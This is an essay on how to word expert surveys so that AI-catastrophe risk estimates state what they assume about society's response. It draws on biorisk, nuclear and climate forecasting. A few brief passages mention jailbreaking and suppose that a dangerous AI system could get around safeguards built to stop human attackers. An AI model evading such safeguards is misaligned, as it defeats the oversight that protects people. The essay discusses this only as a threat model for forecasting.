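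The definition of the response may explain this. It assumes that companies make sensible efforts to reduce risk, and it is hard to picture those same companies racing recklessly, so the scenario already excludes part of that problem. The 0.42 comes from at most 68 experts, and the 95% confidence interval for their business-as-usual figure runs from 12.0% to 21.6%.

All the percentages in the table are means, so the most worried experts have the most influence over the ratios. Suppose one expert lowers their estimate of a risk from 40% to 20% and another lowers theirs from 2% to 0.2%. The mean falls from 21% to 10.1%, a ratio of 0.48, even though the second expert thinks the response removes nine-tenths of the risk.

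### What the experts had to imagine

Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short because they worried that a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor the experts on a number whose practical meaning was unclear. Experts who tested the survey beforehand took "pragmatic" to mean realistic measures in the near term. But panel members may still have pictured different policies, which would make the gap between the scenarios hard to interpret.

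The written comments show how much the experts had to assume. One who rated the risk of discrimination listed bias audits, diverse training data, human oversight and basic legal compliance, then allowed that these might be patchy, poorly enforced or undermined by competition. Another expert could have imagined the same measures with competent enforcement and given a lower figure. Readers could then mistake a disagreement about whether governments would enforce the measures for one about whether the measures work.

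The scenario also leaves open whether experts should treat the efforts as simply imposed or as evidence of other changes. An expert might infer that something alarming had happened, which would raise the second estimate, or that governments had become more competent in general, which would lower it. The ratios in the table measure the effect of the response only for experts who made neither inference.

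Asking for the two estimates side by side may have created part of the gap. Anyone who gives the same answer twice implies that sensible efforts achieve nothing, and people who work on AI risk may be reluctant to imply that. Expected severity fell for all 24 risks, but some of the comments were much more pessimistic. In the third round, the experts were given an AI-written summary of comments on misalignment, which described scepticism about pragmatic mitigations as dominant. It cited one expert who thought they would reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount". The panel's estimate for misalignment still fell by nearly half.

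Sceptics may be more likely to write comments, so this mismatch doesn't prove that the format inflated the gap. Giving each scenario to a separate group would be a better test. The experts also saw each other's answers between rounds, so their agreement about the size of the gap is weaker evidence than it would be if they had answered independently.

### From single risks to a total

The ratios don't measure how much the response changes the risk of AI catastrophe as a whole, because the 24 risks overlap and the experts didn't estimate the chance that at least one of them becomes catastrophic. The overall ratio might be close to those in the table if the same few disasters account for most of the figures, but it would be closer to 1 if the risks were independent. For instance, with 24 independent risks of 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 92%, and halving every risk lowers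 that only to 71%, a ratio of 0.77.

The experts also gave no probability for either scenario, so their answers can't be combined into overall estimates. If these were the only two possible futures, the overall estimate for dangerous capabilities could fall between 12% and 21.5%, depending on how likely the mitigations are.

The business-as-usual scenario assumed that practices would stay as they were in late 2025. That has arguably not been true since the US export-control directive of June 2026, so the scenario's estimates are now a poor guide to what will happen.

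### Named safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the response much more specifically. It examines whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, could help people cause epidemics. The Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Such an epidemic would be smaller than the catastrophes in most AI surveys, but the study separates the danger from the response unusually clearly.

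The median expert gave a baseline risk of 0.3%. The experts then assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median rose to 1.25%. Finally, they added two kinds of safeguard:

- Developers of the most advanced models must keep the models' internal parameters private, so that outsiders can't download a model and strip out its protections. They must also guard against *jailbreaking*, which means tricking a model into giving help that its developer has blocked.
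- Major economies require companies that make DNA and other genetic material to order to screen their customers and orders.

With both safeguards in place, the median fell to 0.4%. The ratio of 0.4% to 1.25% is 0.32, a stronger effect than any in the Delphi table. One plausible reason is that the safeguards cover expert help and genetic material, both of which this kind of attacker needs. Another is that the experts were told which safeguards to assume, so they didn't have to guess how ambitious "pragmatic" efforts would be.

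The safeguards appear to cancel about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds, since they remove 0.85 of the extra 0.95 percentage points. But the 0.3% baseline is an unconditional estimate, so it already includes some chance that AI will be this helpful to non-experts. If a forecaster gives that a 10% chance, her estimate for a world without such AI would be about 0.19%, because (0.1 × 1.25%) + (0.9 × 0.19%) is roughly 0.3%. By her estimates, the safeguards would leave the risk at 0.4%, about twice what it would be without such AI.

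Screening DNA orders would also stop some attackers who never used AI, so part of the drop to 0.4% may come from the risk that existed before AI. In that case, the safeguards would remove less than nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study reports when forecasters expected the AI capabilities to arrive, but gives no probability that governments and companies would adopt the safeguards. At least one of the timing forecasts was too late. Most participants thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If safeguards take years to become law, this earlier arrival leaves less time to enact them than the forecasters had assumed.

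Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a clearly labelled no-response estimate for a narrower danger, an epidemic started deliberately by one person or a very small group. The paper puts the current risk at 0.15% a year, rising to 1.0%, "absent further mitigations", if AI can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning of an attack. The model includes a step at which existing defences may catch or stop the attacker, so the 1.0% is the risk with today's defences and nothing added.

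### Agreement about ratios and disagreement about levels

People disagree far more about the size of these risks than about what safeguards would do. Righetti's 1.0% estimate has a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. By comparison, the safeguards in the earlier study changed the median about threefold.

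The same forecasters later learned the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Of those with access to LLMs from mid-2025, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, and most forecasters had expected the LLMs to help much more. Among the 65 who answered again, the median estimate of the risk of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Like the narrower range for warming that Ord described, this drop came from learning more about the danger, not from any new safeguard.

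Nuclear experts have also given very different levels and similar ratios. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Both groups then considered six policies together:

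- All nuclear-armed states ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests.
- They review their systems for ways a weapon could be used by accident or mistake.
- They join a secure network for communication between leaders in a crisis.
- Seven nuclear-armed states sign a treaty to stop making material for weapons.
- The US president loses the sole authority to order a nuclear strike.
- The five long-established nuclear powers agree on limits to AI in nuclear command systems.

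The median expert thought the package would cut the risk by 50%, and the median superforecaster thought it would cut it by 42%. These percentages were close even though the experts' starting estimate of the risk was five times the superforecasters'.

### Counting only what a policy causes

Williams and colleagues separated observed from imposed responses by telling participants to consider only what a policy would cause and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about the world. If the United States and Russia signed an arms control agreement, for example, participants were supposed to count how limiting the number of weapons might lower the risk, but not the possibility that the agreement was a sign of improved relations.

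That instruction makes the nuclear figures better evidence of a policy's effect than the figures from the 2023 collaboration on AI, where most participants took adoption itself as a good sign about the world. The instruction may still be hard to follow. Someone who pictures every nuclear-armed state, including North Korea, joining the same communications network has to imagine this happening without any improvement in relations, and may still assume some improvement when answering.

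The nuclear survey also gives some reassurance about asking for two estimates side by side, because its participants were willing to answer that something would make no difference. In the first part, they gave the risk of nuclear catastrophe both if a particular event happened and if it didn't. For several events, including summits between rival countries and a North Korean nuclear test, the median forecast didn't change. However, those questions were about events, and it may be easier to dismiss a summit than a policy designed to reduce the risk.

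### When the experts also say how likely the response is

The nuclear participants also estimated how likely each policy was. For the two most popular, the crisis network and the safety reviews, the median expert gave a 15% chance that governments would act within three years to put each one in place. The 2023 collaboration also asked for such probabilities for AI policies.

Experts can expect a package of six policies to halve the risk and still give a 5% estimate overall, because they think the full package is unlikely to happen. An expert who gives the crisis network a 15% chance can't consistently give more than 15% to all six policies together, so even a very effective package has little influence on the overall estimate.

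Both kinds of answer can be used to estimate what a campaign for a policy would be worth. Participants estimated each policy's chances again, assuming a non-profit team had $500 million to promote it. The median expert's probability rose from 15% to 25% for the crisis network and from 15% to 30% for the safety reviews. The network was expected to cut the risk by 25%, compared with 20% for the reviews.

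Suppose an expert held all these median views and thought each policy equally likely however great the danger. Her 5% overall estimate already includes a 15% chance of the network, so by the identity her estimates are 3.75% with the network and about 5.22% without it. The response effect is therefore about 0.72, slightly stronger than the 0.75 she would get by dividing 3.75% by her overall estimate. For the reviews, her estimates are 4% with them and about 5.18% without them.

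| Policy | Gap between the two estimates | Rise in probability from funding | Fall in overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network | 1.47 points | 10 points | 0.15 points |
| Safety reviews | 1.18 points | 15 points | 0.18 points |

On these numbers, the money would do slightly more good if spent on the less effective policy, because governments are easier to persuade to adopt it, though combining medians from different questions can mislead. A funder who looked only at response effects would have chosen the network without considering how easily governments could be persuaded. The Delphi study can't be used for this kind of calculation for AI because it doesn't give response probabilities.

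### How much disagreement the response can explain

These ratios allow a rough check on whether unstated assumptions about society could account for the disagreement over AI risk. Suppose two forecasters differ only in that one assumes business as usual and the other is certain that the mitigations will be adopted. With the Delphi ratio of 0.56 for dangerous capabilities, the first forecaster's estimate would be 1.8 times the second's. With the biorisk study's ratio of 0.32, it would be about three times the second's.

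A factor of two or three is far too small to explain the widest disagreements. The two sides in the 2023 collaboration ended with medians more than 160-fold apart. Different assumptions about society's response could explain that gap on their own only if the response would remove over 99% of the risk, the sceptics were certain it would happen, and the concerned participants were certain it wouldn't.

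The measured ratios might understate what society could do, because "pragmatic" efforts exclude drastic measures such as a lasting ban on the most powerful systems. But even with an enforced international pause, the concerned participants' median estimate in 2023 was about two-fifths of what it was without one.

Ratios for smaller disasters also may not apply to extinction. A response might prevent a larger share of extinctions than of million-death disasters if smaller disasters usually come first and give people time to strengthen their defences. It might prevent a smaller share if an AI system capable of killing everyone could also get around the safeguards that stop a human attacker. Much of the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned participants was about this second possibility, so a forecaster who uses a ratio from the biorisk study to estimate extinction risk is assuming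 an answer to that dispute.

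## Wording questions so that the assumed reaction is explicit

A question that asks how large the risk is if society doesn't respond has to describe what people would still do. For an asteroid this is easy, because it follows the same path whatever people do. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains that scientists extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin farming.

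A reader of the essay argued that AI has no such baseline. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to divert it and might succeed. Counting that effort could bring the estimated risk close to zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that the effort is unnecessary. An asteroid estimate should therefore leave out human action, but an AI estimate can't, because without human action there would be no AI. The reader thought forecasters avoid this problem by imagining that AI becomes more capable while safety doesn't improve, and called that hopelessly unrealistic, since companies make their systems controllable as part of making a good product.

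The reader put climate change in between. Without climate policy, a company has no reason to care about its own carbon dioxide emissions, so a world without such policy is fairly easy to picture. Even so, *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report by the US Climate Change Science Program, points out that any emissions scenario contains some assumptions about policy.

Probabilities can still inform AI policy, even though the missing baseline rules out a meaningful estimate for "AI with no safety work". A government considering a law needs the risk with that law and the risk without it, and both estimates can assume that companies do the same commercial safety work.

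### Four baselines

Survey authors have at least four ways to describe the world without a response:

| Baseline | What continues | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Laws frozen at a date | Everything except changes in the law | Governments can act under old laws |
| Present trends continued | Safety work and regulation grow as they have recently | Some of the response is already in the trend |
| No further AI-specific measures | General law and ordinary product development | Much safety work is also product development |
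| A named package withheld | Everything else people would do | Other measures may replace the package |

Assuming that laws don't change is the easiest condition to define, because anyone can look up which laws were in force on a given day. But it still allows new government action under existing laws. The US export-control directive of June 2026 used existing powers, so a respondent could assume more orders like it and still meet the condition.

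A frozen baseline is also a poor forecast. Before the hurricanes of 2005, the agencies planning for Louisiana's coast used a single scenario, in which sea level kept rising at its existing rate. *Global-Change Scenarios* contrasts this with projections that the global rate might increase two- to fourfold this century.

California's water planners extended present trends instead. One scenario in their 2005 plan included the water that people would save without any new policy, for example by replacing old equipment. A similar AI scenario would include the improvements in control that companies make for commercial reasons, which would answer much of the reader's objection. But respondents have to agree on which trend to extend, because someone who extends the burst of government activity in 2026 assumes much more regulation than someone who extends the average of the past ten years.

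Saeri and colleagues used the third option for business as usual. It is open to the reader's objection, because training a model to follow instructions is both a safety measure and a selling point.

The best way to judge a policy is usually to ask what the risk would be without that specific set of measures, provided that the question says whether other measures may take their place. Suppose a licensing law would cut the risk from 30% to 10%. If the law doesn't pass, there is a 50% chance that companies agree on weaker rules, which would leave a risk of 20%. The risk without the law is then 25% if respondents may count the companies' rules and 30% if they may not, so the law is worth either 15 points or 20. A legislator deciding how to vote needs the 15-point figure, because the companies might agree on their own rules if the law doesn't pass.

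*Global-Change Scenarios* has a useful rule for deciding what else belongs in the background, which is to treat other people's decisions as uncertain events and the forecast user's own decisions as choices. Someone designing a sea wall can't affect global emissions, so the forecast should include whatever climate policy is likely. An official deciding whether to cut emissions can't use that forecast, since it might show mild warming only because it assumes the cuts will happen.

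A British ministry considering a licensing law should ask experts to estimate the risk of catastrophe with and without the law, and to include in both estimates whatever they expect the American and Chinese governments to do. If the ministry is preparing for treaty talks, it should instead ask for estimates with and without joint action by all three governments.

Deciding what to assume about future governments is harder. Relying on them to do most of what is needed to prevent a catastrophe is risky, but assuming they will do nothing could justify excessive sacrifices today. The simplest survey wording lets respondents assume that future governments will do whatever the respondents expect them to do in the circumstances.

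### The dispute over climate scenarios

Around 2001, climate scientists argued about whether to assign probabilities to possible futures. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had published 40 emissions scenarios in 2000 in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, which describes such scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts". The developers refused to rank the scenarios by likelihood. They highlighted six as "equally sound" but denied that this meant equally likely. Emissions in 2100 were 5.2 billion tonnes of carbon in one of the six and 30 billion in another.

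In May 2001 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature*, arguing in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) that combating global warming requires first assessing how likely it is. Two months later Grubler and the scenario report's lead author, Nakicenovic, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely.

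The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) set out two positions on whether experts should supply probabilities. One side held that if they don't, decision-makers will make up their own, without the techniques experts use to control bias. The other side held that when people dispute even the basic models, experts' probabilities may misrepresent the uncertainty.

The first side correctly predicted what users would do. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, many later studies counted scenarios or treated every value in the range as equally likely. People who read an AI estimate with no stated assumption about society similarly have to supply the assumption themselves.

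Opponents of assigning probabilities to scenarios also argued that publishing a probability could make it wrong, because people may respond by changing the behaviour the scenario describes. *Global-Change Scenarios* answers that this matters only if the scenario strongly influences its users and those users strongly influence emissions. It adds that a scenario published without a probability is also presented as somewhat plausible, so it could provoke the same reaction. The first answer is weaker for AI than for climate, because a few company heads and national leaders might both read an estimate and be able to act on it.

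The opponents' better argument was that nobody can say where one complicated story about the future ends and the next begins. *Global-Change Scenarios* accepts much of this, finding the case for probabilities strongest when a scenario mainly projects one quantity and weakest when it tells a rich story. Later researchers did assign probabilities to some scenarios. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* compares them with probabilistic simulations and finds a widely used high-emissions scenario unlikely for the second half of the century.

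Forecasters can reasonably give a probability to "a treaty limiting AI training is in force on 31 December 2030" because it will be either true or false on that date. "Society takes AI seriously" could describe many different reactions, with no clear test for whether it has happened, so it is harder to forecast.

*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) proposes a way to compare policies without agreed probabilities. An analyst starts with a policy, tests it across many possible futures, and reports how likely the bad ones would have to be before another policy became better. Suppose an AI policy would halve whatever risk exists and costs as much as society would pay to remove two percentage points of risk. The policy is worth adopting if the risk without it is above 4%, so experts who put that risk at 10% and 50% can both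 support it without settling their disagreement.

This method still relies on judgment, as Lempert and colleagues acknowledge, because the analyst chooses which models and policies to test. An insurer also can't use it to set a price. But it makes the two conditional risks worth collecting even from people who have no idea how likely the response is.

### Six drafting steps

1. Name the outcome and the period. The period should begin after the date set for the response. Otherwise "no treaty by the end of 2030" includes futures in which a catastrophe in 2028 stopped the talks, and the risk without a treaty comes out too high.

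2. Name the response, who must carry it out, how strong it must be and by when. "Serious regulation" leaves all of this open. Say what people may do instead if the response doesn't happen.

3. Say whether respondents *learn* that the response did or didn't happen, or whether something *imposes* that result. People respond more when they see more danger, so the two versions can even disagree about whether the risk is higher with a response or without one.

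4. Ask how likely the response is. This is the one answer that anybody can check soon. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no forecaster has a track record on extinction, but they accept that forecasters can earn one on nearer events.

5. Ask for the risk with the response and the risk without it, using the same answer format for both.

6. Ask for the total risk, and compare it with the total implied by the other three answers. The comparison needs the "learn" version of the risks, because the identity holds only for those.

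The answer format in step 5 can greatly change the estimates. In a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when the question asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples such as being struck by lightning. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* cites this 750,000-fold difference as a warning about wording. If a survey asked for one conditional risk as a percentage and the other as odds, the ratio between them would be meaningless.

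Smaller changes in wording also affect estimates. The same post cites an AI Impacts survey in which the median dates for full automation were 69 years apart, depending mainly on whether the question asked about "tasks" or "occupations". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

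A survey can ask for the total estimate before or after it mentions that society might react. Asking afterward gives people a chance to include the reaction. The survey could randomly assign half its respondents to each order. If those asked afterward gave clearly lower totals, that would suggest the others had left some of the reaction out. This is close to a direct test of sleepwalk bias, but it would not be conclusive, since describing a treaty in detail may make it seem more likely than it is.

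### A full set of questions

This set asks about a treaty between the United States and China. A survey author can substitute another response and other dates.

> An *AI catastrophe* is an event, or a connected series of events, that is caused mainly by AI systems or their use and that, within five years, kills at least 10% of the people who were alive when it began.
>
> *The agreement* is a legally binding limit on the computing power used to train any single AI model. It must apply in both the United States and China and let inspectors from outside each country check compliance. One treaty or two matching national laws would count.
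>
> 1. What is the probability that an AI catastrophe begins before 1 January 2031? For the remaining questions, assume that none has.
> 2. What is the probability that the agreement is in force on 31 December 2030?
> 3. What is the probability that the agreement is *not* in force on that date, but at least one of the two countries has its own legal limit on the computing power used to train an AI model?
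> 4. Suppose you learn on 1 January 2031 that the agreement is in force. What probability would you then give to an AI catastrophe beginning by the end of 2050? Include anything you would infer about the world from the two countries having agreed.
> 5. Suppose you learn instead that the agreement is not in force. What probability would you then give? Include any other measures by governments and companies, or a later agreement, to the extent that you would expect them.
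> 6. Without supposing anything about the agreement, what probability do you give to an AI catastrophe beginning between 1 January 2031 and the end of 2050?
> 7. Suppose a trade dispute that has nothing to do with AI decides whether the two countries sign. What is the probability of an AI catastrophe in the same period if the dispute ends in time and the agreement takes effect? What is it if the dispute prevents the agreement? Count only what the agreement itself would change. As before, other measures may follow.
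> 8. What did you imagine governments and companies doing in questions 4 and 5? Did you find any of the situations hard to believe?

Suppose a respondent answers 2% to question 1, 20% to question 2, 30% to question 3, 12% to question 4, 17% to question 5 and 16% to question 6. The answer to question 6 is consistent with the others, because (0.2 × 12%) + (0.8 × 17%) = 16%. The respondent's total risk up to 2050 also includes the years before 2031, so it is 2% + (0.98 × 16%), or about 17.7%.

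The same respondent answers 9% and 18% to question 7, which implies that the agreement would halve the risk. Dividing the answer to question 4 by the answer to question 5 gives 0.71, which makes the agreement look much less effective. The respondent expects the two countries to agree mainly if AI turns out to be alarming, so an agreement would be a sign of higher risk, and this raises the answer to question 4.

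Eight questions are a lot to ask, but experts in other fields have coped with far more. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project that needed several thousand conditional probabilities from specialists for a medical model of the oesophagus. Earlier methods had gone badly, so the researchers drew a separate figure for each probability, with a few lines of text describing the condition, such as a tumour's shape and length, beside a scale marked with numbers and words. They grouped the figures so that a specialist could consider all the outcomes under one condition together.

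An AI survey could borrow the separate text and scale for each condition. It could also show questions 4 and 5 on the same page, which makes the comparison easier but, as in the Delphi study, may widen the gap between the answers.

### When there is room for only one question

A survey with room for one question should usually ask for the all-things-considered estimate, because a no-response estimate needs several sentences to define its baseline. For example:

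> What is the probability that AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2050? Give the number you would bet on, after allowing for everything you expect governments, companies and the public to do about the danger, including things nobody has planned yet.

The final phrase matters because a respondent might otherwise count only laws that already exist or that somebody has proposed.

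With hundreds of respondents, researchers can still learn about the reaction without asking anyone a second question. They can randomly assign a third of respondents to the wording above, ask another third for the risk if a named package is withheld, and ask the rest how likely the package is to be adopted. Comparing the first two groups shows how much the assumption shifts a typical answer. This design can't show whether any individual's beliefs are consistent, and the three medians need not satisfy the identity.

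### Checking the answers

The overall risk must lie between the risk if society responds and the risk if it doesn't. If a respondent gives 10% with the response, 30% without it and 35% overall, at least one answer is wrong. A respondent who used these answers as betting prices would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, which philosophers call a *Dutch book*. He would pay £35 for a ticket worth £100 if the catastrophe happens. He would also sell two similar tickets, one for £10 that is valid only if society responds and one for £30 that is valid only if it doesn't, and refund the one that turns out to be invalid. Any £100 payments cancel out, so he loses £25 if society responds and £5 if it doesn't.

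A total inside the range also implies a probability that the response will happen. If the same respondent gives a total of 12%, the implied probability is 90%, since (30 − 12) ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.9. If he put it at 40% in the earlier question, the survey should show him both figures and let him decide which answers to change. The analyst shouldn't correct the total automatically, because any of his four answers could be wrong.

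Small gaps don't matter. Boris's answers of 60%, 5% and 30% imply a total of 15%, but if he rounds everything to the nearest five points, his stated total could differ from that by five points without being inconsistent. The analyst should also check each person's answers before taking medians, since the medians can be inconsistent even when every person's answers are consistent.

Researchers who put these questions to language models need the same checks. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tested models on the next day's return for a single asset and found that the consistency of their probabilities changed with the wording even when the events did not. Some of the largest increases in inconsistency came from irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a statement that the user felt optimistic. Averaging helped only modestly.

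Consistent answers can still be useless if the question defines society's response vaguely. If it does, respondents to question 8 will describe different measures, or the same measures with different levels of enforcement. Researchers can catch this earlier with a pilot survey that lists about six hypothetical actions and asks testers which ones would count as the response. If the testers disagree, the definition needs more work.

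A definition can also be so strict that near misses don't count. Suppose a strict treaty has a 10% chance, and a slightly weaker treaty that would work just as well has a 40% chance. The risk is 10% with either and 30% with neither. "No strict treaty" then covers both the weaker treaty and complete inaction, and the risk in that case is

(0.4 × 10% + 0.5 × 30%) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 21%

Anyone who reads the 21% as the risk if nobody acts will understate that risk by almost a third. Question 3 is meant to expose this problem. If many respondents answer it with a high probability, the survey should divide society's response into levels and ask for the risk at each.

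The lowest level should then be no response. The critic of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel similarly complained that the slowest of its three scenarios for AI progress already included household robots that could load a dishwasher. One of the report's authors replied that respondents were choosing the *best match*, so the slowest scenario also covered anything slower. That is a fair reading of the instructions, but a list whose lowest option is already high may still raise people's expectations.

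Some conditions are clear but hard to believe. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* describes experts who had to judge the probability of an effect with all its causes fixed. They considered some combinations of causes inconsistent, and trying to imagine these only confused them more. "AI kills thousands of people every year until 2050 and no government does anything" could have the same effect. Respondents may leave the question blank, give the same number for both conditions, or invent an explanation, such as a world dictatorship, and answer for that scenario.

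Question 7 uses a trade dispute because it gives respondents a believable reason for the result without giving them information about AI. No single dispute could explain 20 years of total inaction, so a question that assumes this would work better with a shorter period or a narrower response.

How much harm an unbelievable condition does depends on how people will use the answer. If a respondent thinks the response has a 98% chance of happening, a 20-point error in the estimated risk without it changes the overall risk estimate by only 0.4 points. But the same error changes the estimated benefit of the response by the full 20 points.

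### When readers mistake what a number measures

Careful wording does not prevent a survey's answers from being misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) follows the predictions of several hundred experts. Its first report, in November 2025, presented the average expert as giving a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

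A predicted share of votes is not a probability. The critic gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. The answer will be close to 0% or 100%, however likely an eruption seems today.

The AI question is less clear-cut, but it has the same problem. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average share she expects is (0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 26%, and the most likely share is 10%. She could reasonably give either answer, but neither matches the 20% chance she gives rapid progress.

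By early December, the Institute had corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The report's author defended the question because it let the Institute reward accurate answers. Votes can be counted, whereas there is no official answer to how fast AI progressed. A survey can keep this advantage by asking for both the scenario's probability and its expected share of the vote.

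Readers could also misunderstand what the 23% figure assumed about society. Respondents were told to judge what AI would be *able* to do, because regulation, social norms or slow adoption might keep people from using it. The Institute's summary of the rapid scenario described AI writing prize-worthy novels and developing new cures for cancer. Someone who saw only the summary could easily mistake it for a forecast of what AI would be doing in 2030, after society had reacted.

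Questions about society's response can cause the same confusion. "What percentage of experts in 2031 will say that governments responded adequately to AI?" would be easy to score, but an answer of 30% wouldn't mean a 30% chance of an adequate response, so nobody could use it as P(R). Researchers can guard against this by printing the exact question beside every headline number. They can also show a draft summary to someone who hasn't seen the survey and ask them to write down the question they think the experts answered.

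## How earlier dangers were met, and what had been predicted

Nobody has yet had to respond to an AI catastrophe, so forecasters estimating how likely society is to respond to one can start from whether people responded to earlier dangers. They first need to sort the cases. A predicted disaster may not have happened because people averted it, because it was never likely, or because it is still to come, and only the first is evidence that society responds.

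Suppose experts warn of 100 dangers, 40 of which would never have caused a disaster. People respond effectively to 30 of the other 60 and fail to stop the rest. No disaster occurs in 70 of the 100 cases, so someone who credits society for all 70 will think it succeeds 70% of the time, when it prevented only half of the disasters that would otherwise have happened.

### Nuclear weapons

On 21 March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In a later answer he said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s.

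Kennedy qualified his warning with "unless we are successful", according to Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963*, at a time when talks with the Soviet Union on a nuclear test ban were going slowly. That condition makes the warning close to a no-response estimate, but later writers seldom treat it as one. Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, quotes the same sentence with an ellipsis in place of the condition. A contributor to the blog Duck of Minerva (2012) wrote that Kennedy had predicted as many as 25 nuclear powers. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, a survey of such forecasts since 1945, writes that he predicted 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states, although Kennedy's figures included the four that already existed.

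Three months later, US intelligence agencies finished a secret estimate of their own, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963). They listed eight more countries with the money and skill to build nuclear weapons within ten years: China, Israel, India, Japan, Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany. But they thought only China had started a weapons programme. They expected Israel to try "unless deterred by outside pressure", and said the other six had so far done only peaceful nuclear work.

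China tested a bomb in October 1964, and most experts think Israel had one by the end of the decade. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, a year after the ten-year period ended. The agencies' expectation was nearly right for its decade, while even the lower of Kennedy's two figures for 1975 was more than twice the true number. Someone who knew only the public warning would conclude that the US government had badly misjudged the danger, when it also had a good all-things-considered estimate that was unpublished.

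Yusuf finds that forecasts of how many countries would get the bomb were far too pessimistic overall, and that independent experts did worse than the intelligence agencies. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton thought there could be 32 potential nuclear states by 1995. In 1975 the CIA named ten more countries with the ability and a motive to build nuclear explosives. Of these, only Pakistan and South Africa built them, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons. There were nine nuclear-armed states in 2012, according to Duck of Minerva, and no others are known to have joined them since.

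Yusuf traces many of the early errors to a habit of asking which countries *could* build a bomb instead of which wanted one. To that extent, a flood of new nuclear states was never likely, but governments also worked to prevent one. American analysts believed in 1960 that European countries would hold back as long as they could rely on US protection, and the 1963 estimate predicted that German interest in a bomb would rise if trust in that protection failed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1970. Alarming forecasts helped to win support for such measures, so some of them may have helped to prevent the spread they predicted.

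Nobody can say precisely how many countries the guarantees and the treaty stopped from getting nuclear weapons. The guarantees also predate Kennedy's warning, so whether they count as part of the response depends on the baseline. They are background for someone judging the test ban, but for someone asking whether governments can contain a dangerous technology, they are probably the most important thing governments did.

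The agencies also made the opposite mistake. Five days before the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, they still thought the most probable date was mid-1953.

### The ozone layer

The clearest case of an averted disaster began in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the high-altitude ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Early estimates of the damage were unstable. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that a US scientific panel put the eventual loss of ozone at 7.5% in 1976 and later raised this to 16.5%, while a British government report expressed doubt that such figures meant much.

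When governments met in Montreal in 1987 to negotiate a treaty, they had separate estimates for different levels of response. According to Albritton's *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, scientists told them that the world would lose about 10% of its ozone in under 75 years if CFC emissions kept growing by 3% a year, and at most 2% if governments froze emissions. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency expected current trends to cause 40 million skin cancers and 800,000 deaths among Americans over 88 years, and thought that reducing CFC use would lower the risk by 90%. Few AI surveys give policymakers such clear estimates for different levels of response.

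The public acted before governments did. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery*, describe boycotts of spray cans in North America and Scandinavia that led manufacturers to switch to substitutes before any ban. Several of these writers worked on the treaty and admire it. Their data show that emissions stopped growing around 1975 but were climbing fast again by 1985, after producers found new customers such as electronics firms. Albritton recalls that for a while the problem seemed likely to resolve itself. A forecaster in 1980 could easily have believed that society had already responded.

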